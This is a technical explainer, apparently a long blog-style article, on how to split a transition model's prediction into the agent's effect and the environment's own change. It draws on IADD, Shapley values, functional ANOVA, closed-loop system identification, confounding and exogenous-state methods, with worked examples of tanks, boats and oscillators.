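Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, build the act-first order into a world model called IADD ("Intervention-Aware Dynamics Decoupling"). The first stage takes the state and the action and outputs an intermediate state, meant to be the state just after the action. The second stage turns this into the next state without taking the action as a direct input. In their car example, pressing the accelerator changes the velocity, and the car then moves.

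Write the stages as p_act and p_env, so that F(s, a) = p_env(p_act(s, a)). Training compares only the final output with the data. We can therefore slip any invertible map G between the stages, as long as we undo it afterwards:

p_env(G⁻¹(G(p_act(s, a)))) = p_env(p_act(s, a)).

The new first stage is G applied after p_act, and the new second stage is p_env applied after G⁻¹. Predictions don't change. If G halves the amount of salt in the pond example, the first stage outputs 0.5(8 + 4) = 6 and the second stage does nothing. The agent added 4 kilograms of salt, but in this model its action removes 2.

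Liang and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring p_act(s, a0) = s, so the null action leaves the intermediate state equal to the current one. With G in place, the first stage would return G(s) under the null action, so G(s) has to equal s. The network doesn't have to learn this condition, because the program copies the current state into the intermediate one when the action is null.

It follows that p_env(s) = F(s, a0), so the second stage is simply the null-action transition. The intermediate state s̃ then satisfies

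F(s̃, a0) = F(s, a).

s̃ is the state from which doing nothing would have led to the same result. For the pond it is 12 kilograms, because 12 halves to 6, so the agent's effect is 12 − 8 = 4 kilograms. The equation gives 4 even if the agent acts in the evening. The null-action condition makes the act-first split unique, but it doesn't establish that acting first is the right description.

The full model is more complicated. Its intermediate representation has an observable part, which has the same coordinates as the state, and a latent part, which can carry other information about the action and random noise. The null-action condition applies only to the observable part. Liang and colleagues' first theorem concerns two such models that give the same distribution of next states for every reachable state and action. It concludes that their observable intermediate states are identical under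 two conditions:

- **Injectivity.** The second stage must never send two different intermediate representations to the same next state. It must also be smooth and have a continuous inverse.
- **Coverage.** The next states that follow the action must also occur after a null action from some state.

The proof uses the map H = p̄_env⁻¹ ∘ p_env, which translates the first model's intermediate representations into the second's. Suppose an action leads to next state y, and the null action in state s also leads to y. By injectivity, each model has only one intermediate representation that leads to y. Because the null action leads to y from s, the observable part of that representation must be s in both models, so H leaves it unchanged.

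Coverage is harder to satisfy than it may sound. Suppose the agent has paused at every salt level in the pond from 0 to 10 kilograms, and those pauses end with 0 to 5 kilograms. If the agent instead starts at 8 kilograms and adds 4, the pond ends with 6, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. Covering it would require a recorded pause at 12 kilograms, a level the pond may never have at the start of a day.

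### Pauses in the oscillator experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the split on a simulated damped oscillator, a system like a weight on a spring that gradually loses speed. The state is its position and velocity. An action a between −1 and 1 instantly changes the velocity by 0.8 tanh(a), and the oscillator then moves on its own for 0.15 time units. The simulator records the state between these two steps, but Liang and colleagues used that record only for evaluation.

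Liang and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 transitions. In ordinary transitions, the action depended strongly on the state, with some added noise. The team replaced between 0% and 40% of these with null-action transitions and tested each model on 10,000 new transitions with nonzero actions.

| Null actions in training data | Error in intermediate state | Correlation with true action effect | Error in next state |
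|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.043 | 0.346 | 0.000233 |
| 10% | 0.379 | 0.718 | 0.000216 |
| 20% | 0.238 | 0.604 | 0.000233 |
| 30% | 0.037 | 0.888 | 0.000242 |
| 40% | 0.0109 | 0.973 | 0.000243 |

The mean squared error fell by 99.7% for the intermediate state but barely changed for the next state, where it was slightly higher with 40% null actions than with none. Someone selecting a model by its prediction error would choose the one trained with 10% null actions, whose intermediate-state error was about 35 times the lowest.

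The intermediate error with 10% null actions is also large compared with the effect the model is meant to learn. An action can change the velocity by at most 0.8 tanh(1), or about 0.61, and it never changes the position. A trivial model that always output the current state as the intermediate state would therefore have a mean squared error of at most 0.61² / 2, or about 0.19. The models trained with 10% and 20% null actions did worse than that, and only those trained with 30% or more clearly did better.

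Liang and colleagues also applied their method to five simulated robot-control tasks, where they replaced 10% of the agent's real actions with null actions. They trained a separate model on those pauses to generate more of them. The full method, which also changes how the agent evaluates its actions, earned rewards that matched or exceeded those of standard methods. But these rewards don't measure how accurate the split was, and the oscillator results are a reason not to assume that it was accurate.

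The table comes from one random seed. The correlation fell between the 10% and 20% rows, so chance may considerably affect individual rows. The drop from 4.043 to 0.0109 is much too large to dismiss, though I wouldn't rely on 30% as a threshold for other systems.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this success either, because a network could output the current state as the observable part for every action and pass the action to the second stage through the latent part. This would satisfy the null-action condition and could predict perfectly, but it would give the agent no effect on the observable state. Requiring the second stage to be injective would exclude this solution, because different pairs of state and action can lead to the same next state, but the training loss doesn't enforce injectivity. In the experiment, the second stage maps four numbers to two, and no continuous map from a four-dimensional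 region to a two-dimensional one is injective. The second stage can therefore be injective only if the latent numbers add no independent variation.

Even a perfect intermediate state would differ from the result of subtraction. Suppose an action raises the velocity by 0.5. IADD should give a velocity change of 0.5 and no change in position. By the end of the step, the oscillator has converted some of this added velocity into movement, so subtracting the null-action prediction gives about 0.47 for the velocity and 0.07 for the position. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent pushed the weight into something needs the numbers from subtraction.

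### A tank that overflows

A tank holds at most 10 litres and now contains 6. A pipe and the agent can each add 3 litres during the next step, so there are four possible cases: neither adds water, only the pipe does, only the agent does, or both do.

| Pipe | Agent | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Adds nothing | 6 |
| On | Adds nothing | 9 |
| Off | Adds 3 | 9 |
| On | Adds 3 | 10 |

The agent's share of the change is 10 − 9 = 1 litre if we count it last and 9 − 6 = 3 litres if we count it first. The interaction is 10 − 9 − 9 + 6 = −2 litres, because 2 of the 6 added litres spill over the edge. Averaging the agent's share over both orders gives its Shapley value, 2 litres.

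Climate scientists do the same arithmetic. In *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2020) ask how much of the cooling in the last ice age came from lower carbon dioxide and how much from large ice sheets. They use four simulations, one for each combination of ice-age and pre-industrial settings. Changing carbon dioxide first and then the ice generally gives different shares from the reverse order. Averaging the shares from both orders gives a split that doesn't depend on the order and adds up to the total change.

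Subtracting the null action always counts the agent last, so the action part includes the whole interaction. This reduces the agent's share of the water level from 3 litres to 1, but increases its share of the spill. Neither source causes a spill on its own, but together they spill 2 litres, so the agent's share is 2 litres if we count it last, 0 if we count it first and 1 on average. An auditor investigating the spill would reach different conclusions from the same transition model, depending on which of these shares they used.

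The act-first split that IADD uses doesn't help here. With the pipe running, every intermediate level from 7 to 10 litres leads to a full tank, so the second stage is not injective and we can't recover the intermediate level from the final one. If the tank started at 6 litres, the agent could have added anything from 1 to 4 litres. Recording the spilled water as well as the level would fix this, since we could then calculate from the total how much water had entered.

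Counting the agent first by direct comparison requires data on what happens when the agent acts while the pipe is off. An agent can pause, but it usually can't switch off its environment, so the log often contains no such case. Without one, we can't calculate the interaction or the Shapley value. Climate scientists can hold carbon dioxide constant in a simulation, but a typical world model has an input for the agent's action and none for stopping everything else. If the log includes days when the pipe happened to be off, and the state records the pipe's setting, a model can learn from those days.

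The earlier contrast between states needs only F at two states and two actions to show whether an action's effect varies with the state. To find this interaction between the action and the environment's own change, we also need to know what happens when that change is absent.

### What Shapley values assume

The Shapley value extends the average to any number of factors. To compute it, we add the factors one at a time in every possible order. A factor's share is the average change in the outcome when it is added. Lunt and colleagues noticed that, in the cases they checked, this gave the same result as dividing every interaction equally among the factors involved. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proved that both methods are standard formulas for the Shapley value, so they always agree. For the tank, the agent's share is 3 + ½(−2)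 = 2 litres. For the algae, it is 50 + ½(10) = 55 grams.

This rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never changes the outcome must get nothing. If we add two outcomes together, each factor's share of the sum must be the sum of its shares in the two outcomes. Two factors that have the same effect in every combination must get equal shares.

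The last condition is the most questionable when one factor is an agent and the other is a pipe. The agent and the pipe each get 2 litres because they are interchangeable in the arithmetic, even if the agent could see that the pipe was running. Gao and Zhao give a related example in which a television presenter reads out a weather model's forecast. They argue that the model deserves all the credit, rather than half, even though the two forecasts are identical.

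The shares also depend on what counts as one factor. Suppose the pipe's 3 litres come from two pipes that add 1.5 litres each. If we count each pipe as a separate factor, the agent contributes 3 litres when it enters first, 2.5 when it enters second and 1 when it enters last. Its average is about 2.17 litres instead of 2, although the same amount of water entered the tank.

Interactions can be large, especially when the outcome has a threshold like the edge of the tank. Jansma used a simplified climate model with 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic eruptions. The outcome was how far and for how long warming exceeded 2°C up to 2100, measured in degree-years. The full response was 141.3 degree-years, but the responses to each factor alone added up to 108.9. The remaining 23% came from interactions. Calculating the shares exactly took 16,384 runs, one for every combination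 of factors. For larger problems, Jansma recommends averaging over a random sample of orders.

### What functional ANOVA assumes

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant, plus an effect for each input, plus separate terms for interactions. It measures each effect from an average instead of a null action. For independent inputs, the constant is the overall average, and an input's main effect is how much the average changes when that input is fixed at a particular value.

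Suppose the pipe and the agent are each active half of the time, independently, and the tank always starts at 6 litres. The average final level is 8.5 litres. When the agent adds water, the average is 9.5, so the agent's main effect is +1, and the pipe's is the same. With both active, the interaction is 10 − 8.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 litres, compared with −2 when we measured from the case with neither active. If the pipe runs 90% of the time instead, the agent's main effect falls to +0.6, because its water spills more often. The tank and the agent's action are the same, so an auditor who finds different main effects at two sites may only be seeing a difference in how often the pipes run.

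Main effects can also miss an action's influence entirely. In another of Gao and Zhao's examples, two independent coin flips each give −1 or 1, and the outcome is their product. Each flip affects the outcome, but its average effect is zero because the other flip determines the direction, so functional ANOVA assigns the whole outcome to the interaction. If one flip were an agent's action and the other were the state, listing only main effects would make the action appear to do nothing.

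The formula for independent inputs rarely suits an agent's log, because agents usually choose their actions in response to the state. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) handles dependent inputs by requiring each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs. It proves that the split is unique if the inputs fill a box and their joint probability density stays above some positive minimum everywhere in it. Under this condition, the data can favour some combinations of state and action but can't leave any region of the box empty. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen, 2016) points out that the dependent version fails for inputs confined to a simplex, such as proportions that add up to one, and considers Shapley values as an alternative.

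An agent that adds water only when the tank is below 5 litres leaves a large part of the box empty. One that always adds half of the missing water covers only a single line in it.

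## A controller that always responds the same way: when the data cannot separate state from action

The last two sections covered how to split a transition model that is already known. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the logged data may not be enough to determine the transition model itself.

Let x be how many degrees warmer a tank of liquid is than the room. The tank loses some heat on its own, and every hour a controller also sets a chiller to a, where a = −5 asks for 5 degrees of cooling. Suppose the temperature follows x′ = Ax + Ba and the controller always chooses a = −0.5x. Substituting the policy into the equation gives

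x′ = (A − 0.5B)x.

The log shows that x′ is always 0.4x, so A − 0.5B = 0.4. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. Here is what four of them imply for a tank that starts an hour at 10 degrees and ends it at 4:

| A, B | Prediction if the chiller is off | Environment part | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.65, 0.5 | 6.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9, 1 | 9 | −1 | −5 |
| 1.4, 2 | 14 | +4 | −10 |

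All four models fit the log perfectly. If A = 0.4 and B = 0, the chiller is broken and the tank cools by itself. If A = 1.4 and B = 2, the tank would keep heating up without the chiller, as a chemical reactor might. An auditor with only this log couldn't tell whether the controller is preventing a runaway or has no effect.

The null-action rule doesn't help, because we don't know the null-action prediction, Ax. The controller chooses a = 0 only when x = 0, and every model predicts that the tank then stays at 0. A longer log doesn't help either, even if random disturbances keep changing the temperature, because the controller responds to each new temperature with the same −0.5x.

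The same problem exists for any transition model F(s, a) and any deterministic policy. We can add to F any function g(s, a) that is zero whenever a is the action the policy would choose in s. Unlike h(s) in the first boat example, g changes predictions, but only for actions that the log doesn't contain.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses assumptions about how large or how smooth the outcomes are to derive bounds for actions that a policy never takes. For the tank, an engineer might know that the chiller never heats the liquid (B ≥ 0) and that the tank doesn't move away from room temperature on its own (A ≤ 1). Then B is between 0 and 1.2, but at 10 degrees the tank's own cooling could still account for any share of the 6-degree drop, from none to all of it.

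### Disturbing the controller on purpose

Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, which means estimating a system while a controller runs it. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which the data can't separate the gain of a process from the gain of its controller, though each would be easy to measure on its own. Knowing the controller's gain solves the problem if something outside the loop, such as a change in the target temperature, also excites the loop.

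We already know the tank controller's gain, so only the outside excitation is missing. Suppose an engineer adds a random signal r to the controller's choice, so that a = −0.5x + r. Then

x′ = 0.4x + Br.

If raising r by 1 raises the next temperature by 1 degree, B is 1, and A is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Engineers call this the indirect method, because it first estimates how the whole loop responds to r and then uses the known controller to work out the rest. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) extends it to neural networks. The method has to separate the response to r from the noise circulating in the loop. If the system and the controller are both linear, it can do this exactly, but otherwise the separation is in general only approximate.

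Changing the controller also works. If the engineer switches from a = −0.5x to a = −0.7x and the tank now follows x′ = 0.2x, we have a second equation, A − 0.7B = 0.2. Together with the first, it gives A = 0.9 and B = 1. This relies on the system being linear, because the log still contains only two actions for each temperature.

Sufficient variation in the inputs is usually called persistent excitation. A single input is persistently exciting of order L if no fixed weighted sum of L consecutive values, with weights that are not all zero, is always zero. In *A Note on Persistency of Excitation* (2005), Willems and colleagues showed how much excitation is needed to recover the behaviour of a linear system without noise. For the tank, which has one state variable, order 2 is enough. Without disturbances, each chiller setting is 0.4 times the one before, so a′ − 0.4a is always zero and the input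 only reaches order 1.

Random disturbances would break this pattern and make the chiller settings look persistently exciting. But A and B would still be impossible to separate, because a would still equal −0.5x. In a noisy loop, separating them requires the action to vary when the state is the same, not just over time.

This variation can arise without a probing signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that, for a class of linear systems, a controller that has a long enough delay or is complicated enough makes the system identifiable. For example, if the tank's controller responded to the temperature from an hour earlier, the same current temperature would occur with different chiller settings. In the paper's setting, a sufficiently rich probing signal makes the system identifiable with any controller.

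When a system has several inputs, they also have to vary separately for us to identify the effect of each. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves that a linear system is unidentifiable if a smaller set of numbers determines all of its inputs. If a tank has two chillers that always run at the same setting, we can estimate their combined effect from the log, but not how much each one contributes.

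A different training objective can't replace the missing variation. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) trains a world model to pick out the action the agent took from several alternatives, given the history and the next latent state. This rewards the model for keeping information about the action that it might otherwise discard. The method favours alternatives that resemble what the behaviour policy would do after the same history. If that policy is deterministic and the alternatives match it exactly, they all equal the real action, so the model can't do better than chance.

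### Two margins for a learned world model

In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *DWM*) extend this theory to models that learn their own state from observations. They assume that the true latent state z follows a standard Gaussian distribution and that states and actions are jointly Gaussian. The next state is

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

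where ξ is Gaussian noise independent of both z and a, and the distribution of states stays the same over time. The learner sees g(z), where g is an unknown invertible function. An encoder turns this into a learned state, which must also follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and a predictor uses the learned state and the action to predict the next learned state.

Two numbers determine whether this works. The representation margin concerns the state. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The margin is

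λmin(R) − λmax(R)²,

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The first term is how predictable the least predictable direction of the state is, and the second is an upper limit on how predictable any purely nonlinear feature can be. If the margin is positive, the encoder does best by learning the true state up to a rotation or reflection Q, which a later section discusses.

The transition margin, ρ, measures action excitation. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the action given the state, so with a single action it is the variance that remains once we know the state. The tank's original controller has ρ = 0.

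Their main theorem is that if both margins are positive, every model that minimises the expected prediction error recovers the state as Qz and the average transition as Q(Az + Ba). This holds for every state and action, including combinations that are very rare in the data. If a = 0 is the null action, subtraction then correctly splits the transition into an environment part, Q(Az − z), and an action part, QBa.

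### How a small training error can hide a large one

The theorem requires only that ρ be positive, so any amount of noise in the policy is enough in principle. A little noise may not be enough in practice, because a second theorem shows that for any d > 0, there is a model whose extra squared error is d on the policy's own actions and d/ρ on counterfactual actions. The counterfactual actions have the same average in each state as the policy's actions, but a variance of 1.

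We can check this with the tank. Suppose the true values are A = 0.9 and B = 1, and the controller now chooses a = −0.5x + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then ρ is 0.1² = 0.01. The model with A = 0.65 and B = 0.5 makes the error

(0.65x + 0.5a) − (0.9x + a) = −0.5(a + 0.5x),

which is −0.5 times the controller's noise. The mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 on the controller's actions. On actions with a variance of 1 it is 0.25, which is 100 times larger.

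For the model in which the chiller does nothing, the two errors are 0.01 and 1. If hourly disturbances to the temperature have a variance of 1, even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 1, and this one has 1.01. A 1% difference in test error would be easy to miss or to attribute to imperfect training.

The increase in squared error can exceed the factor of 100. Splitting the transition requires a prediction for the null action, which may be far from anything the controller does. At 10 degrees the controller's average setting is −5, so a = 0 is 50 standard deviations away. The model with A = 0.65 and B = 0.5 is then wrong by 2.5 degrees, and its squared error of 6.25 is 2,500 times its squared error on the controller's actions.

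More data reduces the error in the estimated B, but slowly. In ordinary regression, the standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of the disturbances divided by the product of the standard deviation of the controller's noise and the square root of the number of transitions. If the disturbances have standard deviation 1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 transitions with controller noise of 0.1, but only 100 with controller noise of 1.

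### Experiments with two-dimensional states

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions. They hid the true states behind one of four nonlinear distortions, such as a spiral, and trained each model on 100,000 transitions. They repeated every experiment five times for each distortion.

One set of experiments used actions chosen independently of the state, which kept ρ at 1, and varied the representation margin from −0.26 to 0.24. Errors in both the state and the transition fell as the margin grew, with no jump at zero. So a positive margin is sufficient for the theorem, but a slightly negative one leads to only slightly larger errors.

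The other set of experiments varied how much of the action was noise and how much was a fixed response to the state, while keeping the overall spread of actions the same. With no noise, the models accurately predicted the results of the policy's own actions, but they were badly wrong about other actions and couldn't separate A from B. Adding noise improved both. The smallest nonzero noise level was 0.2, where the theoretical factor is 25, and the counterfactual actions had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The experiments therefore support the trend but don't test the exact formula.

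A planner then used these models to choose among 210 sequences of six actions. When the training data had little noise, the planner often chose sequences that ended far from the goal. Its error fell almost to zero when the data had plenty of noise.

The theory covers only linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a fully observed state, and it doesn't establish how much data a learner needs. The amplification theorem shows only that a bad model with a small training error exists, not that training finds one, although the experiments suggest that it finds something similar.

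The theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the action. This assumption fails if the agent can see a disturbance that the log doesn't record, and no amount of action excitation in the log can fix it.

### A headwind that makes the motor look harmful

In the earlier headwind example, the throttle seemed to have no effect. With a stronger headwind, it can seem to reduce speed. Suppose a boat moves 10 metres a minute in calm weather with its motor off. Each minute has an even chance of a headwind, which slows the boat by 4 metres a minute. The motor adds 3 metres a minute, and the agent turns it on only when it senses a headwind.

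| | Calm | Headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Motor off | 10 | 6 (never happens) |
| Motor on | 13 (never happens) | 9 |

In the log, the boat moves 10 metres in each minute with the motor off and 9 metres in each minute with it on. A model trained on this log will predict that turning the motor on reduces the boat's movement by 1 metre. The motor actually adds 3 metres, but the wind moves the boat 4 metres less in the minutes when the motor is on. If someone controlled the motor without regard to the wind, the boat would average 11 metres with the motor on and 8 with it off.

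This log has action excitation, since the motor is on half the time and its setting varies even when the boat's recorded position is the same. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that missing actions and hidden variables are separate obstacles. Two environments can produce identical data but respond differently to an action that the policy never takes. This can also happen when the data include every action, if a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome.

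The difference lies in how the model averages over the wind, w:

learned from the log: P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, w) P(w | s, a)

if someone sets the action: P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, w) P(w | s)

Both sums run over the possible winds. In the log, the motor is on only when there is a headwind, so P(w | s, a) is 1 for a headwind when the motor is on. If someone sets the motor from outside, the probability of a headwind stays at one half. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, show that the data identify only the first average when the policy responds to a hidden context. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents built from several language-model modules, where hidden factors can influence both what one module does and what happens to another.

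To separate the motor's effect from the wind's, we need a record of the wind and also some minutes in which the agent departs from its rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the standard adjustment, known as the backdoor criterion, which compares actions under the same value of the confounder and then averages over the confounder's natural distribution. But the agent on this boat always turns the motor on in a headwind and never in calm weather, so there are no different actions to compare under the same wind. This is the same problem we had with the tank.

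Liang and colleagues describe a driving example as confounding. A car accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near its destination, so in the data, the positions that follow acceleration are smaller than those that follow braking. The car's current position influences both its action and its next position, but the log records the current position. The problem is missing action excitation, because the car doesn't try different actions at similar positions. If it sometimes braked near the start and accelerated near the end, a model that takes position into account could learn the right effects from the same kind of log.

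### What can be recovered without a record of the wind

The cleanest solution is to choose the action at random. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which any method that learns only from observation must do badly in at least one environment. With a single informative intervention, a method can choose perfectly in all of them.

One intervention would also be enough to find the motor's effect if the log recorded what the agent intended to do. Suppose the agent is about to leave the motor off and someone turns it on. The agent's intention shows that the weather is calm, when the boat usually moves 10 metres. With the motor on it moves 13, so the motor's effect is 3 metres. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, discuss policies that use the agent's initial intention to choose its final action.

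If nobody can override the agent, something else may have changed its actions at random. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) uses such influences, called instrumental variables, which affect the action but have no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the harbour office locks the motor on days picked by lottery. The boat averages 9.5 metres a minute on unlocked days, when the motor runs half the time, and 8 on locked days. The difference is 1.5 metres a minute, so the motor's effect is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 metres a minute. If the motor's effect depended on the weather, this calculation would give only its effect in a headwind, because the lock makes no difference in calm minutes.

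Another approach uses a recorded variable through which the action takes effect. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) assumes that such a variable exists and that earlier actions don't influence the hidden causes. On the boat, this variable might be the propeller's speed. If weeds jam the propeller at random, the log will include minutes when the motor is on but the boat moves only 6 metres. Comparing these with the usual 9 metres gives an effect of 3 metres. This wouldn't work if the wind also affected the propeller directly.

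Indirect evidence about the hidden context is less useful for splitting a transition. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use observed proxy variables to correct a policy's expected reward, under conditions that let them invert the relationship between the proxies and the context. Their transition model is still the average under the old policy. For the boat, such a model would still predict 9 metres with the motor on and 10 with it off, even if the rewards were right.

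With none of these, we can still calculate bounds. Suppose we know only that the boat always moves between 5 and 15 metres a minute. The motor was on in half of all minutes, and the boat moved 9 metres a minute then. If the motor had also been on in the other half, the boat could have moved anywhere from 5 to 15 metres a minute, so its average with the motor always on is between 7 and 12. With the motor always off, the average is between 7.5 and 12.5. The true values, 11 and 8, lie inside these ranges, but the motor's effect could be anywhere from −5.5 to +4.5.

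These are Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. For two actions they always allow an effect of zero, so they can never show whether the motor helps or hinders. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) proves that bounds of this kind can't be improved without further assumptions. (A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real process.) The paper also extends the bounds to sequences of actions. Their width, as a fraction of the possible range, is then one minus the probability that the agent took that sequence. If the motor has a probability of 1/2 of being on in each minute, independently of the other minutes, the probability that it is on for five minutes in a row is 1/32, and the bounds cover 97% of the range. Taking account of what happened during the sequence can narrow them considerably.

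Cornish and colleagues use the bounds to look for errors in a simulator, since observational data can't prove it correct. If a simulator predicted an average of 14 metres with the motor on, that prediction would be inconsistent with the log, whatever the hidden causes were. They applied this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The test can miss errors, though. For example, the model that predicts 9 metres with the motor on and 10 with it off would pass because both predictions are within their bounds, even though it gets the sign of the effect wrong.

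Bareinboim and colleagues describe how an agent can first learn as much as possible from confounded data and then run its own experiments to settle what remains.

### A model of every action, or only of those that occur

The tank's log can be used to predict what the tank and its controller will do together, but not what would happen with a different controller. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. An unrestricted environment model predicts observations for every possible sequence of future actions. A support-restricted environment model does so only for actions that have some chance of occurring when this agent interacts with this environment. Given any other action, it returns a failure symbol, ⊥, and keeps returning it from then on.

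Their example is an environment with a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The action "reset" sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent sees a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose each reading is wrong 10% of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 90%. If the agent holds and reads another 1, the probability rises to about 98.8%, and it keeps rising with each further hold that gives a 1.

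An unrestricted model must track all these probabilities, because someone could ask about any number of holds. Each number gives a different prediction for the next reading, so the model needs infinitely many states.

The agent in the example never holds for long. It resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then resets again. The number of states that each kind of model needs is:

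| Model | States |
|---|---|
| Environment, for all actions | infinitely many |
| Agent, for all observations | 3 |
| Agent and environment together | 5 |
| Environment, for actions that occur | 6 |
| Agent, for observations that occur | 4 |

One of the six states in the restricted environment model is the failure state. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the other states always come from the joint model of the agent and the environment, sometimes after a few are merged. A restricted environment model therefore needs at most one more state than the joint model. It can also be much simpler than the environment, so a compact model that predicts an agent's interactions perfectly may represent very little of what the environment could do.

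In this example, the restricted model allows only one action in each of its five ordinary states. We can't compare two actions in any state, so we can't split the model by subtraction, whichever action we call the null action. For the tank with its original controller, a restricted model would return ⊥ for 10 degrees with the chiller off, whereas a neural network trained on the same log would return a temperature. An auditor who finds a world model inside an agent should therefore check which actions the training data contained in the relevant states before subtracting anything.

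Methods that divide a world model into smaller modules don't solve this problem. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for such a division, but only for networks in which past outputs don't influence future inputs. An agent that responds to what it observes creates that influence.

The failure symbol marks only actions that never occur, so it can also miss errors that a hidden cause introduces for actions the agent often takes. If a restricted model learned from the boat's log without a record of the wind, it would predict 10 metres with the motor off and 9 with it on. It would not return ⊥ for either setting, because the agent uses both.

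## Robots among moving distractors: splitting the state into controllable and uncontrollable variables

Every split so far has divided the change in a variable between the agent and the environment. A simpler split assigns each variable entirely to one or the other. A delivery robot waiting to cross a road controls its position but not the rain, so its position goes to the agent and the rain to the environment. This split needs neither a null action nor a combination operator, because it doesn't divide the change in any variable.

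Let e stand for the variables on the environment's side (not the environment part e(s) of earlier sections) and x for all the others. The variables in e are exogenous if the transition model factorises as

p(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = p(e′ | e) p(x′ | x, e, a).

The factor for e′ contains neither x nor a, so nothing the robot does can change the future of e. But e can affect x, for example when rain slows the robot down. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) uses this definition with e and x swapped.

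### Why the largest block

Suppose a log records the rain, the traffic and the robot's position. The rain changes by itself, traffic slows in the rain, and drivers ignore the robot.

| Variables in e | Exogenous? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, trivially |
| Rain | Yes |
| Traffic | No, its future also depends on the rain |
| Rain and traffic | Yes |
| Rain, traffic and position | No, the action moves the robot |

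The three valid choices all describe the same transition model, so prediction error can't be used to choose between them. If e were empty, even the rain would be classed as controllable.

Researchers usually look for the largest valid block, meaning the largest set of variables whose next values depend only on their current values. Merging two valid blocks gives another valid block, so merging all of them gives one that contains all the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) finds that there is also one largest exogenous subspace when blocks are made of combinations of variables. Not every part of that subspace is valid on its own. For example, if rain affects traffic, a block that includes traffic but not rain isn't valid.

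Merging works only because the factorisation also makes e′ and x′ independent given the current state and action. Suppose one lamp comes on at random half the time, and the agent chooses whether a second lamp copies it or does the opposite. Each lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does, so someone who tested them separately would call both exogenous. But the agent determines whether they match. Neither lamp satisfies the full factorisation, because the action and the state of one lamp together determine the state of the other.

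Dietterich and colleagues wanted the largest block to speed up learning. Suppose the reward is r = r_e(e) + r_x(x, e, a). The agent can't affect the future of e, so it can't affect the total of r_e. Any policy that maximises the total of r_x therefore also maximises the total of r. The more exogenous state the learner finds, the more uncontrollable variation it can remove from the reward. They tried this on a simulator built from five days of mobile network data, where the number of active users strongly affects how many people have a slow connection. A learner that ignored the exogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, an ordinary learner had made 73% of the same improvement and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

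Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always help. If B_e and B_x are the total rewards from the two parts, it reduces the variance only when

Var(B_e) > −2 Cov(B_e, B_x).

When the two parts tend to offset each other, their sum can be steadier than B_x alone.

The largest block is useful to an auditor because the agent can eventually affect every variable outside it. If we already know which variables depend on which, we can find the block by hand. We mark every variable that the action changes directly, then every variable whose next value depends on a marked one, and repeat the second step until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked variables are the largest exogenous block. If drivers brake when they see the robot, we mark the robot's position first and the traffic second, which leaves only the rain in the block.

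### Looking for the block in data

Dietterich and colleagues search for linear combinations of the recorded variables. Their "global" algorithm starts with as many combinations as there are variables, then tries progressively fewer. Each time, it finds the combinations whose next values are least correlated with the action and the rest of the state, given their own current values. It stops when this correlation falls below their threshold of 0.05.

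In one simulation, the true variables followed

e′ = 0.9e + noise,

x′ = 0.9x + a + 0.1e + noise,

and the learner saw only two mixtures of e and x. The rewards were chosen to offset each other, so removing the exogenous reward should have slowed learning down. It did so when the learner was given the true split, but not when the algorithms found one. Dietterich and colleagues concluded that they had discovered "additional exogenous state that we did not realize was present".

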